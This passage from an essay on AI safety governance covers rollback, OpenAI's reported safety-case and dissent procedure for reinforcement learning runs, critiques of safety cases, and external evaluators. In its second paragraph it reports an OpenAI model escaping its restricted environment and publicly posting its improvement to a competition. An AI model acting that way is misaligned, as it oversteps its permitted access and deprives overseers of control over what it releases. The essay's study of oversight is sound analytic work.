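Rollback means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. For a steering vector or a line in a system prompt, the developer can simply switch it off. After an edit or fine-tuning, rollback requires a stored copy of the old weights and software that can still run them. The company should practise the rollback before the release, because at full traffic and a rate of 1 in 1,000, each day of delay would add another 1,000 side effects.

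Rollback can't undo an electric shock or recover weights that someone has already downloaded. OpenAI's model once found a way out of its restricted environment and posted its improvement to a public competition. The company quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. A limited release is also unlikely to reveal very rare harms, or slow ones such as customers losing trust in warnings. For severe and irreversible harms, the developer needs the evidence before exposing the first customer.

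### How OpenAI documents changed models

OpenAI has begun to require something like a safety case during training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

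*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team completes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem such as a security flaw could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. In the terms used above, the person writing the dissent searches for defeaters, and the pause is a response to one found later.

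*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore wouldn't apply to a steering vector or a new line in a system prompt. In November, OpenAI said in its account of how it manages frontier risk that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

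A different rule may apply to changes after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. If that description is accurate, a side effect like the concise assistant's could go unnoticed, because an assistant that leaves out warnings can still give them when asked, and so its capabilities haven't changed. A better rule would require a revision after any change to what customers receive.

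### Objections to safety cases

The most common objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss two versions of this criticism from AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could present one convincing case and then stop testing.

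Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly. In established industries, engineers start the case during design, revise it until the system goes out of use, and draw the evidence from a continuing search for hazards. This answers Bowen and colleagues' reading of the method, but not the worry about incentives, because a developer under pressure to release is the kind who will do a safety case badly. A dissent written by another team addresses the incentive more directly, if its author doesn't depend on the training team's approval.

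Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases. In many of them, the developer argues that a system is safe because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case for the concise assistant that consisted entirely of clean test results would have the same weakness. It would be stronger if the developer could also point to design decisions, such as applying the vector at the lowest strength that satisfied customers and not applying it to repair questions.

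Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues argue that time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened that connection. They propose that whoever approves a release should also state what they do and don't understand, and should be able to explain the argument, challenge it and make predictions from it. For example, the appliance company's manager might have to predict what would happen to warnings if someone doubled the vector's strength. Barrett and colleagues worked out such tests for two scenarios but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

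Confidence figures are another weak point. The 95% from a random sample has a precise meaning, but "95% confidence" in a whole safety case is usually somebody's impression. It can also hide the most likely source of error. Suppose a calculation shows that dangerous omissions occur once in a million answers, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. That chance alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected rate, ten times the calculated figure. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires the arguments against the case and the remaining doubts to be stated alongside the arguments for it. This shows readers which doubts remain and lets the sampling figures keep their narrower meaning, though it doesn't produce a trustworthy overall percentage.

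Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company fully implemented them, but he worries about their reliance on listing risks. A safety case that handles every listed hazard still assumes that no other hazard matters. For the concise assistant, that means assuming nobody has overlooked a side effect. The developer should state this assumption as a separate claim and support it with any searches done without a fixed list and with monitoring after release.

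Outside assessors may notice what a company's own staff overlook. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards, and described their work as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, plans to publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.
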